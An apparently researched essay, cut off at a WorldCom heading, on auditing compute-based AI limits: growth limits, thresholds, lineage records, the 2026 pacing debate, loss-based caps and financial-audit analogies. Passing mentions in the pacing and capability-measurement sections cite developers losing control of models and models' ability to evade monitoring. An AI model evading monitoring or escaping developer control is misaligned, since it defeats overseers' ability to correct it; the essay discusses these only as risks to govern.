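# Compute ledgers and model lineage records for auditing limits on the growth rate of AI

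## Growth limits, fixed thresholds and the records they rely on

A growth limit on artificial intelligence caps how much computation a developer may use in one period at a set multiple of what the same developer used in an earlier period. For example, a company might be allowed to use at most twice as much computation to train its models this year as it used last year. A fixed threshold, the more familiar kind of rule, is a number of operations, the same for every developer, that triggers a duty or a ban when a single model or training run exceeds it. In the simple case, an inspector can check a fixed threshold by measuring that run. To check a growth limit, the inspector also needs a figure for last year's computation that nobody has inflated, and needs to know which older models went into the new ones.

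Two kinds of record would hold this information. A compute ledger is a dated record of all the compute a developer used, broken down by workload and kept across periods. A model lineage record traces a model back through its training stages, saved copies and ancestors to the random numbers it started as.

### Compute, checkpoints and parent models

Today's AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs improve, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that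 people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred million billion billion operations. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude means multiplying by about 1.6.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Later stages turn it into something people can use. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Running the finished model is called inference, which also uses compute but does not change the weights.

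During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. Any checkpoint can be the starting point for a different model, and the model it came from is then a parent model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of another. The model that supplied the answers is also a parent, even though none of its weights were copied.

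Whether a developer has kept within a limit can depend on whether a model's total includes the compute used to train its parent model. Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model last year and uses another 10^26 this year to train it further. The new model's total is 6 × 10^26 FLOP if the parent's compute is included and 10^26 if it is not.

### The two rules as formulas

Let C(t) stand for a developer's training compute in period t, say a year. A fixed threshold T is then the rule

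C(t) ≤ T

and a growth limit with growth factor g is the rule

C(t) ≤ g × C(t−1).

A fixed threshold usually applies to each model or run separately, so in that case C is the compute of the largest one. A growth limit could use either that figure or the developer's total compute for the year, as long as both sides of the formula use the same measure.

If g = 2, a developer that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP last year may use 4 × 10^26 this year. If it reported 3 × 10^26 for last year and nobody noticed the error, it could use 6 × 10^26 and appear to comply, so overstating the old figure by 10^26 would give it 2 × 10^26 of extra allowance. A developer that uses its full allowance every year will use C(0) × g^n in year n, where C(0) is the opening figure, the verified amount for the earlier period from which growth is counted. Overstating C(0) by 50% therefore raises every later allowance by 50%. If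 a mistake in the opening figure comes to light, the developer has to publish a restatement, meaning a correction to a figure it has already reported, and every allowance based on the old figure comes into doubt.

Under the formula, a developer that used no compute last year may use g × 0 = 0 this year, so any workable rule would need a separate provision for new entrants. If every developer grows at the full permitted rate, a company with four times its rival's compute keeps that fourfold lead for as long as the rule lasts.

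Under a scheduled ceiling, C(t) ≤ S(t), the maximum rises on a timetable that the regulator publishes in advance, regardless of what any developer did before. It is easy to mistake for a growth limit because a ceiling that doubled every year would produce a similar curve. However, it would let a smaller company catch up with a larger one, and an inspector could enforce it without knowing what either company did the year before.

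### Aguirre's caps and the other meaning of "rate limit"

The phrase "rate limit" already has a different use in this field. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes two hard caps meant to rule out superintelligence. One limits the total compute behind any model output to 10^27 FLOP. The other, which he calls a rate limit, limits a system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. A system running at that speed would take about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations.

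A cap on operations per second does not limit growth from year to year. A developer could hold every system below 10^20 FLOP per second while multiplying its training compute tenfold each year, until it reached the 10^27 FLOP cap. Both of Aguirre's numbers are fixed thresholds, though he wants them to be adjustable. An international agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if safety guarantees became strong enough. But the agency would have to decide on each change, and it would not base its decision on any developer's own history.

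Aguirre argues for regulating compute because it is easy to count and hard to hide. Large-scale AI needs specialised chips that are expensive, scarce and very difficult to make, whereas software can be copied for almost nothing and moved easily across borders. He says that with good accounting rules, compute can be audited "with relatively little ambiguity". He would require reporting well below the caps, starting at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. The reports would be good-faith quarterly estimates at first, with cryptographic proof required later.

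Under the accounting rules in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, a fixed cap needs a lineage record, as well as a growth limit. Aguirre defines training compute using a "compute causal graph", which includes all the computations that could have changed the result if they had come out differently, traced back until a human made a significant change to the input. A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes all the compute of the model it started from, plus the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing the data. A distilled model's total includes the compute of the larger model it was distilled from. In the example above, the total would be 6 × 10^26.

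Aguirre's rules do not require a full compute ledger, because trial models that people look at and discard do not count towards the compute total of the model they keep. A growth limit on a developer's total compute would have to include those trial models, since training them also used compute.

He concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. As chips get faster, a fixed cap applies to ever smaller clusters, and as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Better algorithms are a problem for growth limits too, because a developer could hold its compute flat and still see its models improve quickly.

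### The pacing debate of 2026

Growth limits are part of a wider argument about "pacing", which moved into public policy in the summer of 2026. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By August over 1,300 had signed, according to the think tank IFP. The signatories were concerned about AI that does AI research. IFP cites estimates from the leadership of OpenAI and Anthropic that such research will be fully automated by 2028. It takes seriously the possibility that new abilities in cyberattack or biology would then arrive faster than anyone could prepare defences. It also points to the risks of developers losing control of their models and of a company holding far stronger AI in-house than anyone outside can use. IFP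 fairly calls "pacing" a vague term, since the letter named no mechanism.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by a group that forecasts AI progress, tried to supply some. It defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a jurisdiction, and offers four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results;
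- a cap on the capability of the models a company may use for AI research, for example by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a maximum level of risk, as judged by outside assessors with deep access to the company.

None of these is a growth limit. The compute shares would require the records closest to those a growth limit needs, because auditors would need a verified breakdown of how each developer allocates its compute. But a share is a fraction of the same period's total, so a company could increase its compute tenfold in a year and still comply. The nine-month rule depends on an earlier date rather than an earlier amount, so an auditor would need proof of when training ended.

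Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlined possible legislation that includes "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build better AI models. Here, a speed limit is a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to develop its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted 14, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

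Waiting periods may slow AI progress less than they seem to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because research continues during each wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. These estimates depend on the assumptions of a single forecasting model, but they fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

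Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time and could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure, and has published its own models' scores. An auditor could not use the proposal as it stands. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it does not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

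The main objection to these limits is that rivals, usually China, may not slow down. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Others doubt that American companies would hold back for one another. In June, Scientific American quoted someone who was "not even talking China" and who thought Elon Musk "would never slow down". OpenAI answers that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

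The AI Futures Project argues that the United States has some room to slow down before China catches up. It puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and borrowing American algorithms. In the vocabulary above, the American models are parents of the Chinese ones. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei similarly holds that the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to restrain China. These are informed guesses about a lead that nobody can measure well. If they are right, a purely domestic limit could slow American AI for about a year at most before China caught up, and the AI Futures Project looks to international agreements for anything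 longer.

The records matter most in such agreements. A developer or government that would slow down only if its rivals did too needs a way to check that they have, and under a growth limit it has to trust the rivals' past figures as well as their current ones. IFP warns that slowing AI could also delay cures and economic growth, but it still recommends that the US government start preparing the means of verification now, including a fully verifiable data centre.

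### Whether any growth limit is in force

As of early December 2026, no known law, treaty or voluntary accord sets a growth limit. The US executive order of 2023, which is no longer in force, set a fixed threshold instead, requiring developers to register models above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's 14 days are a voluntary delay, and Amodei's legislation is only an outline.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of several large technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary too. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists four recommended practices: internal controls on what models can do, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to verify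 them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. None of these practices concerns how much compute a company uses from year to year.

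## What an auditor has to verify under each kind of limit

The evidence an auditor needs depends on where the maximum comes from. A published rule sets it for a fixed threshold or a scheduled ceiling, while the developer's own past determines it for a growth limit. To check a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research (work meant to make models more able rather than safer), the auditor compares the compute used for that research with total compute over the same period.

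| Rule | What the auditor has to verify | Periods | If one old record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The compute of each model or run | One, plus the years in which the developer trained any parent model that counts | No effect, unless the record concerns a parent that counts |
| Scheduled ceiling | The compute of each model or run, and the date that decides which year's ceiling applies | As for a fixed threshold | As for a fixed threshold |
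| Growth limit on the developer's own past | This period's compute and the earlier period's, measured in the same way | At least two | The auditor cannot calculate growth from that period |
| Cap on the research share | All compute used in the period, and the purpose of each workload | One | No effect |

Under a growth limit, one missing year prevents two comparisons. If a developer loses its 2026 figure, an auditor can't compare 2026 with 2025, or 2027 with 2026. The auditor could instead compare 2027 with 2025 and allow for two years' growth, which at 58% a year is a factor of 2.5. But a developer that grew by that entire factor in 2026 and not at all in 2027 would pass, even though it broke the limit in 2026.

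### The 0.2 target is a scheduled ceiling

A rule can be about growth without being a growth limit. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, for example, is a 2023 online proposal to keep the growth of machine-learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 to 2050. That rate is about 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58), or a doubling every 18 months. The proposal was modeled on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, which governments could share while disagreeing about how to reach it.

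The proposal turns this rate into a maximum for any model trained anywhere in year t:

S(t) = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (t − 2022)) FLOP.

The ceiling is 10^24 FLOP in 2022, about 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026, 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. It does not depend on a developer's past compute use, so an auditor checking a 2026 model compares the model's total with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and can ignore how much compute the company used in 2025.

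The starting value of 10^24 is a rough reading of a chart by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs. If the reading was wrong, the ceiling is too loose or too tight for everybody, but an auditor still applies the same published table. The schedule's start date was deliberately not tied to the date of the negotiations, so that nobody could get a looser limit by delaying them. Under a growth limit, a developer that saw the limit coming could loosen its own by running more training in the base year. An audit wouldn't correct the higher opening figure, because it would be accurate.

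Each year's measurement may depend on records from earlier years. The proposal counts all the FLOP used on a model since its random starting weights, including the compute behind any pre-trained model it was built on, so measuring a 2026 model may require records from 2024. If a new algorithm divides the compute needed for a given result by some factor, the proposal multiplies the model's total by the same factor. The auditor would therefore also need an estimate of how much compute each new algorithm saved, which no compute record contains.

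### How last year's figure changes the verdict

Suppose a growth limit allows each developer to use at most 1.58 times the compute it used the year before. A developer reports 4 × 10^25 FLOP for last year and 6 × 10^25 for this year, so its growth is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which is within the limit. If it really used 3.5 × 10^25 last year, its growth is 6 ÷ 3.5 = 1.71, which is over the limit even though this year's figure is correct.

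The error makes no difference under a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because 6 × 10^25 is below it either way. It also makes no difference under the 0.2 schedule, because a model that used all 6 × 10^25 would be over the ceiling in every year before 2031, whatever its developer did earlier.

In this case, the developer passes the growth limit only if its opening figure is at least 3.8 × 10^25, so a true figure just over 5% below the reported one would reverse the result. Ordinary measurement error is therefore a problem as well as fraud. Cases this close could be common, because the industry has been growing much faster than a 1.58 cap allows. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending is rising about threefold a year, compared with fourfold at Anthropic. Spending is only a rough guide to FLOP, since prices change and much of the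 money pays for serving customers. Still, companies used to growing that fast would probably use their whole allowance, so a small downward correction to the opening figure would put them over the limit.

The same mistake can happen without anybody lying. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. Suppose last year's 4 × 10^25 included 3.5 × 10^25 for pre-training and 0.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, while this year's 6 × 10^25 covers pre-training alone. The reported growth is again 1.5, but pre-training compute grew by a factor of 1.71.

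In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) thought the exact method of measurement was not critical, since the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a fixed threshold, which a developer growing that fast will soon cross by any method. Under a growth limit of 1.58, however, a change of method alone can raise the measured figure by as much as the limit allows. An auditor would therefore need last year's figure broken down finely enough to recalculate it under this year's definition.

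### A cap on the research share

A share cap avoids the problem of the opening figure but depends heavily on labels. The AI Futures Project gave example minimums of 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute: 70 for outside customers, 20 for published safety research and 10 for capabilities research. If its ledger lists five of those 10 as safety research, it appears to comply. The total is still correct, and last year's records would not reveal the error. The auditor would have to look at the jobs themselves and decide what they were for.

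A developer could evade a growth limit on training compute alone by listing some training as customer service. Relabeling jobs would not help it evade a growth limit on its total compute, because the total would stay the same.

Anthropic has begun to publish such figures, including a measure of how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. These evaluators may see more than they can publish. The evaluation group METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A regulator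 with its own inspectors could accept this, but a rival that has agreed to slow down only if Anthropic does would have to rely on METR's judgment.

California may soon need a breakdown of compute by purpose too. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include independent verification at every stage of training and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. If the state set that cap as a share of compute, its auditors would have to separate the compute used to build successor models from the rest.

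### Why a fixed threshold needs some history

Like Aguirre's caps, California's SB 53 sets a fixed threshold that an auditor can't check without some of a model's training history. The 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

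A model can cross the legal threshold years after its main training run. For example, a model that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning in 2026 has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers it. An inspector who measured only the 2026 work would find 2 × 10^25 and conclude that the model was far below the threshold. If the 2025 record is missing, the inspector cannot determine whether the law covers the model.

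SB 53's strictest category, the "large frontier developer", already depends on the previous year's figures, since it requires annual revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act*. Companies record revenue in their ordinary accounts, but no comparable record exists yet for compute. The department must review these definitions every year. The statute, copied in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires it to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, and to aim for definitions that make this possible.

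SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and as a "derivative" of the original otherwise. An auditor would have needed a separate figure for the fine-tuning compute and proof of which model the developer started from.

A much lower threshold has the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. A file could list ten separate runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, each just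 under the ban. If every run after the first started from the previous run's final weights, the ten are together one run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an auditor could discover this only from a record of the starting weights.

The MIRI draft limits fine-tuning as well as training from scratch, which deals with part of this. But the inspector then has to know whether a given run is fine-tuning or training from scratch, and that again depends on where its weights came from. This question would arise immediately, because some published models already exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

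An auditor needs fewer past records to verify a threshold than to verify a growth limit. For SB 53, the auditor traces one model back through its own training and can ignore the failed experiments and abandoned models of 2025. Under a growth limit on total compute, a missing record of any one of those can make the starting total wrong.

### The case for counting only the main run

Heim and Koessler favor counting only pre-training compute, which would spare auditors most of this work. They point out that the research linking compute to performance describes pre-training, so rules that add later stages have no empirical basis. They also considered the later stages too small to matter, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. And they thought it impractical to keep re-measuring,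 because developers fine-tune the same model many times and much of that work happens at other companies.

The practical objection is still reasonable, particularly for openly published models that thousands of people can modify. The argument from size looks weaker than it did in 2024. Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and developers have since relied on them heavily. A recital in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts the compute used for fine-tuning and even for generating synthetic data.

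If a growth limit counted only the main run, the opening figure would be easier to verify, because an auditor would have a few large runs to check each year instead of thousands of small ones. But a developer could then hold its pre-training steady, put all its new chips into reinforcement learning and report no growth.

### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took much less, and the models under 10^26 FLOP include ones that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a later clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest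 models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

A fixed threshold of 10^26 meant to pick out the most capable models misses several of them, and better record-keeping would not change that. McCandlish, who reached much the same conclusion, credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains and said Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

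A lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require auditors to trace more models' histories, because more models would be within reach of it and a moderate amount of fine-tuning could carry a smaller parent model over it. The commenter backslashN raises a problem that is harder to fix, which is that many plans for international agreements assume dangerous models need clusters too big to hide, and that assumption weakens as the compute needed falls.

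A growth limit on total compute would at least apply to a company whose individual models all stay under 10^26, though better algorithms weaken this limit too. Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Limits on loss or capability

That weakness is the main reason for measuring the models instead of the chips. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, proposes to do so with pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. To measure loss, a tester gives a model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token, a token being a word or part of a word. If p(i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, then for a text of N tokens

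loss = −(1/N) × [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(N)].

Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and a lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI released scores for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic published its own loss history in response on 4 December. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that this history runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026.

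To verify either history, an auditor would have to re-score archived checkpoints on the same text. The developer would need to have kept each base model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the software that splits text into tokens. It would also need to prove that the checkpoint it hands over as GPT-4 is GPT-4. The auditor would have to make sure that none of the models had trained on the test text. Using newly written text would help, but code written in 2026 may be harder for a 2022 model simply because programming has changed, which would exaggerate the improvement.

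Some of these problems may already affect the published curves. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Re-scoring the old checkpoints would be a good way to check.

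Losses are harder to compare between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the difference in token counts alone could put a model at the edge of the range he is worried about. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this effect. The two companies would still have to agree on a text, since each now uses its own code.

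Loss is easier to audit than compute in one respect, because anyone with the right checkpoint and the test text can measure it again years later. An auditor has to reconstruct past compute use from records.

Under Pachocki's "common limits", developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would be a fixed loss threshold, so the auditor would test only the newest model and would not need old checkpoints. The auditor would need them if the rule instead capped how fast loss may fall from one year to the next. A developer could then report a falsely low loss for last year's model to be allowed a better one this year, much as overstating last year's compute would allow more compute this year.

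In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever a model gains at that stage. Developers can also change the loss by altering the training mix or the test format. Finally, a cap on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

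The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, support the first point. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

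Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. To check a history of capability scores, an auditor would need the finished models as well as the base models. The auditor would also have to run each model with the tools and instructions it had at the time, because these can affect its score.

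## How financial auditors check figures carried over from earlier years

Company accounts depend on earlier figures, much as a growth limit does. A shop calculates the cost of the goods it sold this year by taking the stock it held on 1 January, adding what it bought and subtracting what was left on 31 December. If it overstates the January stock by $1 million, its costs will be $1 million too high and its profit $1 million too low, even if it recorded every purchase and sale this year correctly. Auditors call the January figure an opening balance and have detailed rules for checking it. Nobody has written such rules for compute, so applying the auditors' rules to a compute ledger is an argument by analogy.

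### The audit trail

A company builds its accounts from source documents, such as suppliers' invoices. A bookkeeper enters each invoice in a journal, a dated list of transactions, and the accounting system adds the amount to a general ledger account, such as electricity. The account balances add up to the totals in the published statements. An auditor needs to be able to follow this chain, called the audit trail, in both directions.

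*AS 1215*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US-listed companies, requires the auditor's file to show that the underlying records agree with the published statements. Auditors usually check a sample, so the file also has to identify the items they looked at. An entry might read "every 40th sales invoice, starting with number 452", so that someone else could find the same invoices. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to tell from the file who did which tests, when, and what they concluded.

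### Existence, completeness, accuracy and cutoff

Auditors divide the claim that a figure is right into narrower claims, called assertions. They test each one separately, because a test of one may reveal nothing about another.

| Assertion | Question | Usual test | Example of an error in a compute ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Did everything in the record happen? | Trace entries back to source documents | A training run that never took place |
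| Completeness | Does the record include everything that happened? | Trace source documents forward to entries | A real training run that the developer left out |
| Accuracy | Is the amount right? | Recalculate it from the source document | A run on 10,000 chips entered as 12,000 |
| Cutoff | Is it in the right period? | Check dates on both sides of the year end | A January run entered under December |

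Under a growth limit, a developer gains by overstating last year's compute and understating this year's. An auditor would therefore test the opening figure mainly for existence and the current figure mainly for completeness.

A cutoff error, which records compute in the wrong year, changes both years' figures. Suppose a developer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP last year and 6.8 × 10^25 this year, which is growth by a factor of 1.7 against a limit of 1.58. If the developer dates 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP of this January's training to December, the figures become 4.3 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25, and growth falls to 1.51. The two-year total stays the same, so comparing it with the capacity of the developer's chips would not reveal the error. The auditor would have to check the dates of the runs on either side of the year end.

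### The first audit of a new client

International Standard on Auditing 510 covers an auditor's first year with a client, whether another firm audited the previous year or nobody did. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 510* (2026), the version that Ireland's audit supervisor revised in May, requires the new auditor to:

1. read the most recent accounts and the previous auditor's report, if there are any;
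2. check that the company carried last year's closing balances forward correctly, or restated them where necessary;
3. check that the opening balances follow suitable accounting policies, and that the company has either kept to those policies this year or properly disclosed the change;
4. gather evidence about the balances from the previous auditor's working papers, from this year's tests, from tests designed for the purpose, or from some combination of these;
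5. do further tests if the evidence points to an error large enough to matter, and report any such error to management and the board.

The check on accounting policies would catch the inconsistency in the earlier example, where last year's compute figure included fine-tuning and this year's did not. If the company restates a past year, the opening balance has to match the corrected figure, not the one it first published. Emissions reporting has a similar procedure, in which a company recalculates its base year.

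Since nobody has audited developers' past compute, the first audit under a growth limit would have no earlier working papers to use. The auditor would have to rely on this year's tests and on tests designed specifically to check the opening figures. How useful this year's tests are depends on the type of balance. If customers owed a company $5 million on 1 January and paid in February, the payments are good evidence that the debts were real. A stock count in December is weak evidence of what the warehouse held in January, unless the auditor works backwards from it using the year's sales and purchases. If the count is 900 units, and the company has sold 400 and bought 300 since 1 January, it must have started with 1,000.

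Past compute is harder to check than inventory because a chip's past operations leave nothing physical to count. An auditor could count the developer's chips today and work back through purchases and disposals to find how many it had last year. But that would show only how much compute the developer could have used, and the growth limit applies to how much it actually used.

Later auditors could start from their predecessors' working papers, though IAASA warns that the value of those papers depends on the earlier auditor's competence and independence. Secrecy laws can also limit what a public-sector auditor may share with a private firm. This could be a problem for a growth limit if government inspectors verified the opening figure and a private auditor took over the following year.

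### When the auditor cannot verify the opening balance

If the usual tests don't provide enough evidence, the auditor tries others. If those also fail, the auditor has to state the problem in the published opinion. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are fair in all material respects ("material" means large enough to affect a reader's decisions). Which other type of opinion the auditor gives depends on what went wrong and how much of the accounts it affects.

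| Problem with the opening balance | Material effect on part of the accounts | Material effect throughout the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair except for the possible effect of this matter | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |
| The auditor finds an error that the company has not properly corrected or disclosed | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair except for this error | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |

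IAASA's standard includes an example report for an auditor who was appointed on 30 June and so missed the stock count at the start of the year. The auditor can confirm what the company owned at the end of the year but not how much profit it made, since profit depends on the opening stock. Where the law allows, the auditor may give an unqualified opinion on the year-end position and a qualified one on the year's profit and cash flows.

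A compute auditor might likewise be able to confirm this year's total but not last year's, which would be enough to check compliance with a scheduled ceiling but not with a growth limit.

What counts as a material error would also differ, because the auditor would need to set the tolerance by each developer's distance from the limit instead of using the same percentage for everyone. In the earlier example, an error of just over 5% in the opening figure was enough to reverse the result, and a developer at 1.57 against a limit of 1.58 would have almost no room for error.

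In ordinary accounts, a problem with the opening stock figure usually affects only one year, because the next year starts from stock that the auditor has counted. Under a growth limit, the second year would also start from a verified figure, but that figure could be higher than the limit should have allowed if the first year's opening figure was inflated.

### Keeping the evidence

Under AS 1215, auditors have to keep their papers for seven years after the date they allow the company to use their report. They have 14 days from that date to complete the file. The limit was 45 days before a recent change, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. After the file is due, nobody may remove anything from it, and anyone who adds a document has to record their name, the date and the reason. The file must include any significant evidence that contradicts the auditor's conclusion. If the file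 doesn't show that the auditor did a test, an oral explanation alone is not enough to prove that the test was done.

Section 802 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created two criminal offences, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Under section 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation or other federal matter can go to prison for up to 20 years. Under section 1520, an auditor of a company that issues securities can get up to 10 years for knowingly and willfully failing to keep audit papers for five years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities Enacted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2002) explains that section 1519 filled a gap in earlier law, which covered people who persuaded others to destroy evidence but could miss an "individual shredder" who acted alone before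 any proceeding had begun.

The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* extended the retention period for audit records from five years to seven, to match rules the new oversight board was about to write. It also requires auditors to keep papers that contradict their conclusions. During the consultation, an association of state accountancy boards said the boards' lawyers often complained of receiving only the documents that supported the final report.

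Section 1519 applies to any record, so it would probably cover a compute ledger that a developer falsified to mislead a federal regulator. Section 1520 applies only to financial auditors, so compute auditors would need their own rule. A seven-year retention period might be too short for them, because an opening figure for 2026 would still affect a developer's allowance in 2035, by which time the auditor could have thrown away the evidence for it. Developers would also need a duty to keep their own records, because the SEC's rule does not require auditors to copy everything they examine at a client's offices.

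### WorldCom: costs recorded as assets

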